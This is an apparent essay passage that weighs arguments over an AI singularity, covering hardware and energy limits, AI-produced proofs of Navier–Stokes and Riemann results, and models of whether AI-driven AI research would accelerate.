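Dettmers's own work suggests that there was still much to gain from better software. In January 2026 he described how he had improved a small model that could fix almost none of the bugs in a standard programming test. The model kept getting the names of functions slightly wrong, so he added a search that found the nearest real name, and the success rate rose to 7%. Making sure the model's commands ended properly raised it to 14%. Further repairs brought it to 24%, about level with the much larger GPT-4o. He might call this filling a gap, but people who fear or hope for a rapid takeoff could reasonably ask how many gaps of that size are left.

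The two men discussed their essays that month on *The MAD Podcast*. Fu had already granted that the hardware constraints were real, and Dettmers agreed that AI agents had become so useful that programmers who ignored them would fall behind. They still disagreed about how much more performance the hardware could provide. Dettmers thought the benefits of agents were uneven. He had spent more than 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, timed himself, and found that he was faster without it.

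### The smallest possible energy bill

Physics sets a floor under the cost of computing that no design can avoid so long as it erases information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked it out in 1961. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it, which means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, leaves only one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so erasure lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat. At room temperature, or about 300 kelvin, the heat is at least:

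kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The table compares this with Nvidia's B200, which draws about 1,000 watts, and with the human brain, which runs on about 20. The figure for the brain uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain.

| | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
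| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Brain | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| B200, 4-bit operation | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 40 million |
| B200, 16-bit operation | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 150 million |

These multiples overstate the distance from the floor, because one operation erases much more than one bit. A 16-bit multiplication passes through roughly a thousand logic gates, and each gate discards about a bit. A fair minimum for a conventional circuit is therefore around 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the B200 uses about 150,000 times that. The chip's figures are also for its top speed, which it seldom reaches, and they leave out cooling and the network between chips. Nobody knows what should count as an operation in the brain, and Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way.

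Chips made with ordinary transistors will run out of improvements long before they reach Landauer's limit, because their wires and switches waste energy in other ways. In 2023 three researchers at Epoch AI estimated that such chips could become about 200 times more efficient. If efficiency improves by about 40% a year, close to its recent rate, they would reach that point in the late 2030s. Engineers might go further with reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so escapes Landauer's limit, but nobody has yet built a useful computer that way.

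Dettmers thinks the brain is already at its physical limit. A primate's diet determines how many neurons it can support, he says, and cooking raised that number for humans. But a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut could not supply enough energy if both were bigger. If this is right, it explains why people aren't cleverer than they are. It has little bearing on machines, because their energy supply isn't limited by diet or digestion. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

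Landauer's limit also casts doubt on Dettmers's older argument. In the 2015 essay, he estimated that the brain does about 10²¹ floating-point operations a second and concluded that the singularity was nowhere near. Even at the minimum of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, a conventional circuit would need 3,000 watts to match that rate. Either the estimate was much too high or the brain's operations are far simpler than a chip's. The reply to that essay similarly complained that Dettmers assumed there were no computational shortcuts.

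### When heat becomes a limit

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Removing this heat from a data centre is already very expensive, since a B200 chip gives off several times as much heat per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. The amount of heat is still trivial for the planet. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October 2026. The Earth absorbs about 120 million gigawatts of sunlight, two million times as much.

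Waste heat would start to matter at around 1% of that sunlight, when it would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. To reach that level, data centres would have to use 20,000 times those 60 gigawatts, or about 60 times all the energy humanity uses today. If their power use doubled every year, this would take about 14 years. Building enough power stations would probably become a problem well before the heat did.

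Forecasters sometimes propose avoiding the limit by moving computers into space and surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urges them to think harder about what building one would take.

### The forecast after a year

Dettmers's two years run until December 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong, but scaling did not look close to ending in the first year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling at that pace since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. This is a clear slowdown from roughly sixfold growth in 2023.

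His argument depends on how much of this growth came from better chips. Epoch previously found that computing per dollar, at a fixed precision, improves by about 30% a year. If that still holds, spending must have grown about 1.9-fold a year (1.3 × 1.9 ≈ 2.5), and buying more chips accounts for about 70% of the growth. Dettmers is therefore right that buyers are paying for most of it. But even if he were completely right and chips stopped improving tomorrow, computing power would still double about every 13 months instead of every nine, as long as spending kept growing at the same rate.

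A second estimate from Epoch AI counts more strongly against Dettmers. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do using every AI chip sold so far, and finds that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch says it outpaced raw computing power mainly because of newer chips, and expects its growth to slow. If the total stock of computing power grew about as fast as sales, each unit of it became about 1.8 times better at running agents within a year. Running agents depends heavily on moving data between memory and processor and from chip to chip, so some of the largest recent gains were probably in data movement, which Dettmers considers the bottleneck. He did allow for part of this, since he expected better design of whole racks of chips to help until 2026 or 2027.

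Software gains come on top of the growth in chip sales, and Dettmers himself has reported some. In *dlab Open Source Week*, published nine months after his essay, Dettmers (2026) wrote that with AI agents his laboratory could finish a year's work in weeks, or sometimes days. After a single command, an agent improved the code that runs models on Apple computers without any human feedback. The resulting program stored each weight in 1.5 bits and ran a model with 35 billion weights at 450 tokens a second. The laboratory's software can also fit a model with 125 billion weights onto a single 24-gigabyte card in a desktop machine. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would fill 250 gigabytes.

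This doesn't flatly contradict his essay, which said that going below 4 bits would mean trading speed for memory. Storing weights in 1.5 bits may well involve that trade. But the essay also said that a superintelligence could not greatly improve the software for running models, and an agent well short of superintelligence has since helped to do so in his own laboratory. Training has not stalled either. METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

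The supply of hardware will probably keep growing through the second year of the forecast. SemiAnalysis expects operators to add 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. It is less sure about 2028, and names a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest single risk to construction in the United States. Hardware production also has steps that must happen one after another. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), published on his blog *the singularity is nearer*, the engineer George Hotz points out that a factory takes three months to make a chip, and that a ship from China takes three weeks however clever the AI on board. Such delays lengthen each cycle of the slower feedback loops Ord described, which depend on new hardware.

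Money is the limit Dettmers has the most reason to emphasize. The world spends a few hundred billion dollars a year on AI chips. If that spending kept doubling every year, it would exceed world economic output in eight or nine years. Growth that depends mainly on buying more chips must therefore slow by the mid-2030s, unless AI has made the economy grow much faster by then.

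## Mathematics in 2026: fast progress where checking is cheap

Mathematics is the hardest case for the critics of the singularity. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled three questions that had been open for 80, about 90 and 167 years. Dettmers's limits still apply, because a machine needs chips and electricity to do mathematics, but it doesn't need a body, patients or a factory. The results therefore count against the claim that progress always requires expensive contact with the physical world.

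### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. Shrinking the grid fivefold gives about 6n pairs, because each point on the original grid has twelve others exactly 5 units away (five steps along one axis, or three along one and four along the other). Some distances occur in even more ways, but even with the best grids, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

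Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. If he was right, the number of pairs would be below n^1.01 for all large enough n, and the same would hold for any other fixed exponent above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. For some fixed exponent above 1, arbitrarily large sets of n points can be arranged to give more pairs than n raised to that exponent.

Edwards's *There's a math mystery that's been unsolved for 80 years* (2026) reports that the model found the proof by itself, without special training in mathematics. People had supplied the question, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

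### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid moving with velocity u. The right side adds up the effects of pressure (p), viscosity (ν) and any outside force (f). One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians also call this a singularity, but it is unrelated to Vinge's.

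OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a fluid's speed can grow without limit. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up. Its energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. For example, if a ball of fluid halves in radius while its speed doubles, its energy halves.

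It is easy to choose a flow that reaches infinite speed and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but that force usually becomes infinite too. The AI found a flow in which the enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

OpenAI set teams of agents to work on every open Millennium problem on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. The agents all used an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff asked some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always have smooth solutions, and others to prove that they don't. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used another AI tool to collect the most useful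 ideas from each group, and shared them among the groups. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, finished 88 hours after the start. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The 88 hours leave out a good deal of human work. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the past few years working out how to construct such a force. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also worked on the problem with AI tools for almost a year. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its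 agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

Many experts were also disappointed that the proof used an outside force, because they had wanted to know whether a fluid could reach infinite speed by itself. Within two weeks, three mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method can never show this. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize question is closed but the most important question about the equations is still open. The official problem has allowed an outside force since 2000, and OpenAI deliberately assigned that version to some of its agents. The episode still shows a weakness of exact checking, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone else has to judge whether it was the right statement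 to prove.

### The Riemann hypothesis

According to the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lies on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below any given number is never far wrong. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's error there would be at most about 1.1 million. For much larger numbers, roughly the first half of the estimate's digits would be correct.

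In the summer of 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its AI model Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to be on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted by TechSpot, said that even an optimist would see "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Maynard may have been right about the earlier approaches, since the proof seems to rest on a different one.

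In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) traces the method to Sergei Stepanov, who used it on a simpler version of the problem. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. To show that a curve has few points, the method is to build a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at each of the curve's N points. Then N × m cannot exceed d, so N is at most d/m, and for a given d, a larger m gives a tighter limit.

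Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge began with two ideas that appeared together in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a note in which Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had just published.

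The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. In a separate check, Rubinstein found no errors in any of the 175,187 files (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

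Hardly anyone expected this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who may have been a rival, had been working without AI on a proof of more than 900 pages, but he says it is far from ready.

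### Why cheap checking helps so much

A proof checker such as Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Checking a short proof usually takes seconds, though a proof of 17 million lines takes many hours. The author's reputation and a persuasive style don't affect the result.

Suppose a machine gets each step of a proof right nine times out of ten. If it can check each step as it goes, it only has to repeat the steps that fail, whereas if it can check only the finished proof, it has to start again after every failure.

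| Steps in the proof | Chance that a whole attempt is right | Average steps written, checking only at the end | Average steps written, checking each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 29 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9,700 | 56 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.8 million | 111 |

Real proofs are more complicated, because a valid step can still lead to a dead end. But the table shows why frequent feedback can matter more than a modest gain in intelligence. A machine without step-by-step checks would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time to finish the 100-step proof with as little work as a machine with them.

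In the Navier–Stokes search, the agents first found an argument in ordinary mathematical language and a model translated it into Lean afterwards, so Lean did not guide the search in this way. During the search, the agents must have relied on running code and finding one another's mistakes. Exact feedback may have mattered more in training, where a developer can reward a model for every correct answer without paying anyone to mark its work.

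Cheap failures can still add up to a large bill. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, which would cost $2.6 million at an assumed price of $20 per million tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the computing cost at "millions of dollars", so the run probably cost more than the prize. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens in the whole project, more than half of them on other problems, including Millennium problems that the agents did not solve. A large drug trial can cost ten times as much as the Navier–Stokes run and tests only one drug.

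### Did the machines interact with anything?

One could read these results as refuting the demand for costly interaction, because the systems discovered things nobody knew without making any new measurements of the world. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks abstraction cannot produce progress.

It is less of a problem for Kelly, who was writing about facts that people can learn only by experiment. The axioms of mathematics fit on a page or two, and the answers to all three questions follow from them, so a good enough thinker could have found them at any time. But doctors had to run a trial to learn that more patients would die on ziritaxestat than on placebo.

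The other reading is that the machines did interact with something. They made a huge number of attempts, most of which failed, and in the end they had to pass a check that persuasive wording could not affect. On this view, mathematics is a field in which experiments use almost no resources.

This second reading better describes how the systems work, but it leaves the critics with a weaker claim. A learner seems to need correction that it cannot override, but that correction need not involve a body, and it may take seconds in mathematics and years in medicine. The reading can also become empty. If running a program counts as contact with the world, then almost any success by an AI will confirm the critics' theory, including successes they said could not happen.

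Commentators disagree about how far this success extends. In Mowshowitz's post, Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and Patel draws a similar conclusion about AI research. Williams replies that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so a machine could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

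### The questions came from people

Humans posed all three questions. Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, argues that this matters more than most people think. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra over the past forty years, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. He expects something similar to happen with proof. He ranks choosing questions and founding new fields above proof, and he finds very little evidence that AI can do either.

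Ord gives one reason choosing questions is hard. There are about 10¹⁰² possible lines of 60 characters drawn from 50 symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still too many meaningful ones for any machine to examine one by one. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions while skipping nearly all of the dull ones.

He also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the final theorem except one bit, the answer. This is correct, but counting bits measures a question's length more than its merit. A pointless question can contain as many bits as the Riemann hypothesis, and by the same measure the century and a half of work on answering the hypothesis counts as only one bit.

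Ord's case about new fields is more persuasive. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study curved spaces, spaces with more than three dimensions, and fractals. He thinks someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody had them for another two thousand years. He says that proving theorems inside an existing field brings diminishing returns after a few decades, while a new field provides new questions.

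He published the essay on 23 August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Those results do not contradict it, because he had already allowed for AI that proves theorems far better than any human. He also says that AI might learn the rest very quickly.

### How long it takes to recognise a good idea

Developers could try to train AI to have better ideas, but they would need a way to score those ideas. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos about mathematics, discusses this difficulty in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. A company can announce that its model has disproved a conjecture, because everyone can agree that it has, but an announcement that the model has thought of a very good conjecture would convince nobody.

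His main example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. School students learn a formula for solving equations that contain x², and Italian mathematicians had found formulas for x³ and x⁴ by the sixteenth century. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that these methods depended on symmetry. Rearranging the letters in (a + b)(c + d) in all 24 possible ways gives only three different expressions, which lets you reduce an equation with x⁴ to one with x³. To do the same for x⁵, he needed an expression in five letters that took only three or four forms. No such expression exists, but Lagrange did not prove that there was no formula for x⁵.

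About fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel proved it, and Évariste Galois, still in his teens, found a deeper explanation that led to group theory. The French academy rejected Galois's papers, partly because they were incomplete and hard to follow. Sanderson says many people considered the idea over about a century before mathematicians agreed on its value. Patel, who interviewed him, calls this a hundred-year verification loop, because group theory's importance for physics and cryptography became clear only much later.

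Lean would have accepted a complete version of either proof without indicating that one of them was about to transform mathematics.

Tao had made a related point in March, in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*. He thinks AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate, which leaves people with the harder job of finding out which ones are good. He compares two patterns in the solar system. Johannes Kepler worked out from six planets how the length of a planet's year depends on its distance from the Sun. Johann Bode later promoted a rule for the distances themselves. Uranus turned out to be 19.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, close to the 19.6 that Bode's rule predicted. Then astronomers found Neptune at 30.1, where the rule gave 38.8. Kepler's law was right about Neptune too. Both patterns had fit the earlier data well, so astronomers needed another planet to tell which one would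 hold.

A proof checker now removes this problem for mathematical truth, but not for importance. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, and somebody has to work out which of them matter. Tao suspects that developers may never be able to train AI to judge importance the way they train it to solve well-defined problems, because an idea's value depends partly on what other people later do with it. Counting in tens, for example, is useful largely because everyone does it.

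### How far a machine can get without these abilities

Even if the critics are right about all of this, AI has solved the most famous problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. Tao said in the same interview that people prize the problem because a proof would surely need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds, so AI has probably helped with at least one of those. Sanderson had similarly distinguished connecting two mountains of existing ideas, which he expected language models to be good at, from building a new mountain. The proof looks more like a connection because it uses methods from across number theory, but Williams says it is too long and rough for anyone to judge yet what new ideas it offers.

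There are also hints that AI can choose its own targets. Claude was told to prove the whole hypothesis and instead improved the bound on the zeros. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that this shows AI can do "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems". That seems a little generous, since the bound was a well-known problem closely related to the assigned one.

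A stronger complaint is that people have learned little from these proofs. Maynard and others told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they had struggled to learn anything from the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof is even harder to learn from. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of it, and a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it still relies on thirteen unproved assumptions in place of parts of the Lean code.

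This may improve quickly. By 25 November the proof had a 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed. Shortening proofs might provide a rough early test of new concepts, because a concept that makes many existing proofs much shorter is probably a good one. Such a test might have drawn attention to Galois sooner, though it would not have revealed what group theory would do for physics.

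Human understanding matters a great deal to mathematicians, but a machine can build on a proof that no person has understood. Mathematicians have also published thousands of open problems that are easy to copy into a prompt, so a machine can work on human questions for a long time before it needs to generate better ones.

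## AI research carried out by AI: what the feedback loop needs

AI research is unusual because its product is a better AI, which can then do more AI research. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, did not in itself make OpenAI's model a better mathematician. Few people still doubt that AI has begun to contribute to its own improvement, and even the sceptic Ramez Naam opens his essay by saying so. The dispute is about whether the gains will compound or diminish.

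### When self-improvement speeds up

In this debate, software means everything that lets a fixed set of chips do more, including algorithms, training methods and better-prepared data. Software efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the computing. The returns to software research, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether r is greater or less than one.

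Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that twice the software efficiency means twice the research effort, and that researchers working in parallel never get in each other's way. Then:

1. Efficiency S depends on cumulative effort Q as S ∝ Q^r, so doubling S requires multiplying Q by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
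3. But efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so the researchers supply effort twice as fast.
4. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

That ratio is 1.35 at r = 0.7, so progress slows, and 0.89 at r = 1.2, so progress speeds up. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in all |
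|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.7 years |

This is the growth equation from Kurzweil's model, dW/dt = cWᵃ, with a = 2 − 1/r. If r is above 1, the exponent is also above 1, and efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date, after 55 months when r = 1.2. A minimum time for each trip round the loop, of the kind Ord described, would prevent this. If developing and testing a new model always takes at least three months, the doubling time at r = 1.2 falls to that minimum by the seventh doubling. Growth could still be faster than exponential after that, if each three-month generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last.

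In practice, working in parallel is less efficient, since people wait for one another and duplicate each other's ideas. If doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more useful work, each doubling at r = 1.2 takes about 6% less time than the one before, instead of 11% less. The threshold stays at r = 1, as long as r was measured using the number of researchers rather than the amount of useful work.

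Nobody knows r well enough to say which row of the table applies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for a chess program and about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For AI, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, which is too much uncertainty to settle the question when r is near 1.

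### Researchers who need chips

AI research takes computing as well as thinking, and the computing is left out of the feedback-loop model. AI companies use a great deal of it before they begin the training run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and models that the companies never release. A million automated researchers would have to share the chips for all of this.

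Economists describe such a situation with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour, K the computing available for experiments and E the useful research that comes out, with all three starting at 1:

E = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. A high σ means researchers can make up for missing chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, like drivers and lorries, and p is negative. As L grows, Lᵖ shrinks towards zero and E approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/p) × K. The table shows how much research increases when a company adds researchers but no chips.

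| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

Showing that labour and compute are complements doesn't by itself settle much about how far AI could speed up research. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free labour only doubles the pace of research, while at 0.8 it could do sixteen years of research in one. This ceiling applies to research effort per year, so software would keep improving, though by a smaller percentage each year unless the company bought more chips.

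Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies changed their mix of researchers and chips as relative prices changed. When they counted all research computing alike, σ was 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the leading models, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, so this estimate is effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing.

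The two estimates conflict because the price of computing and the price of a frontier-sized experiment moved in opposite directions. A unit of computing got much cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if computing could replace researchers. But the leading models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale got more expensive, and companies did not run fewer such experiments per researcher.

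Which count is right depends on whether results from small models still hold in big ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, was shown to work in 2017 on eight chips in three and a half days. But Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale, which small experiments would undervalue. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle which count is right, and the answer may well differ from one idea to the next.

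### Chollet, Thorstad and the case for slow progress

François Chollet, then a deep-learning researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is situational. A brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing, and a civilisation full of tools and written knowledge. He wrote that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom achieve anything exceptional, and that no human brain has ever designed a greater intelligence by itself. Improving the brain alone would therefore run into limits set by the rest of that system.

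This is a good argument against the idea of a brilliant machine improving itself in isolation. It is weaker against an AI company, where the automated researchers have the literature, the code, the chips and thousands of colleagues, so their situation is mostly the same as that of human AI researchers. Whether the resulting skill would extend to other fields is a separate question.

Chollet also argues that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science, for example, produces knowledge and instruments that help produce more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he judges that science progresses roughly linearly.

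But whether progress is "linear" depends on the units used to measure it. Suppose the number of scientists doubles every twenty years. If knowledge also doubles in that time, r is about 1, but if it only grows by a fixed amount, r is close to zero. Chollet measures progress by the importance of discoveries, but an important discovery might either add a fixed amount to what people can do or multiply it.

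The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more careful version in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, and he finds little. His reasons are that good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physics sets limits. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

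One of Thorstad's main examples is Moore's law. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise in effort is about four doublings, and transistor density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r, the number of doublings in density per doubling of effort, was around 5. The same economists' figures for the US economy as a whole imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but of the two, only the r for chips would make a feedback loop explode, so Moore's law is evidence against Thorstad's position. He needs to show that AI software resembles the economy more than it resembles chips, and his general arguments don't do that.

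Tom Davidson and a co-author reply to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, in which growth keeps accelerating, from a weak one, in which AI systems doing research bring a period of very rapid progress that need not accelerate. They defend both, and support the strong version with evidence on returns in machine learning. But they think the weak version is much easier to establish and nearly as worrying.

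If r is only 0.7 and automation cuts the next doubling of software efficiency from a year to a tenth of a year, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows. The first eight doublings still take under three years and multiply efficiency by 256, compared with about 8 over the same period at the old pace. This calculation assumes there are enough chips to run the experiments, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is strongest against that assumption.

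### Naam's estimate

Naam gives the most specific sceptical estimate, writing in September 2026 that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He saw no sign of a runaway acceleration, though he expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He points out that maintaining this pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing.

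If a 1% improvement in AI makes possible enough extra research to produce another 1%, the loop has a strength of 1 and can sustain itself. By Naam's figure, the current strength is 0.1 to 0.2. An outside improvement of 1% would lead to a further 0.2% at most, then 0.04%, and so on. For a loop of strength s, the total is 1/(1 − s) times the original improvement, and steady growth speeds up by the same factor. At Naam's values, AI progress runs 11% to 25% faster than it would without feedback.

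In the model with full automation and free experiments, the strength of the loop equals r. Naam's figure is far below most estimates of r, so he must think that much of the improvement in AI does not translate into more useful research. He also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data, some of which arrived within six weeks.

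### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evaluator METR sent a small team to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

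The public evidence rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

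METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's team found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. That redaction is especially unhelpful to a reader who mainly wants to know whether compute limits research. The finding of a substantial acceleration is somewhat more credible because it surprised METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

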